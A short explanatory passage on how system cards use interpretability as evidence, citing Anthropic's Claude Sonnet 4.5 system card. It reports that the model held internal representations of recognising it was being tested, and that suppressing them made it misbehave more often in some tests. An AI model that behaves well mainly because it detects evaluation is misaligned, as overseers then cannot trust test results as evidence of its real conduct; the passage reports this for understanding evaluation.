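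Some system cards use interpretability as supporting evidence. In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card (2025), Anthropic reported internal representations related to the model recognising that it was in a test. When researchers suppressed some of these, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. This helps readers judge how far to trust the model's good behaviour in the other tests, but it doesn't explain how the model decides what to do.
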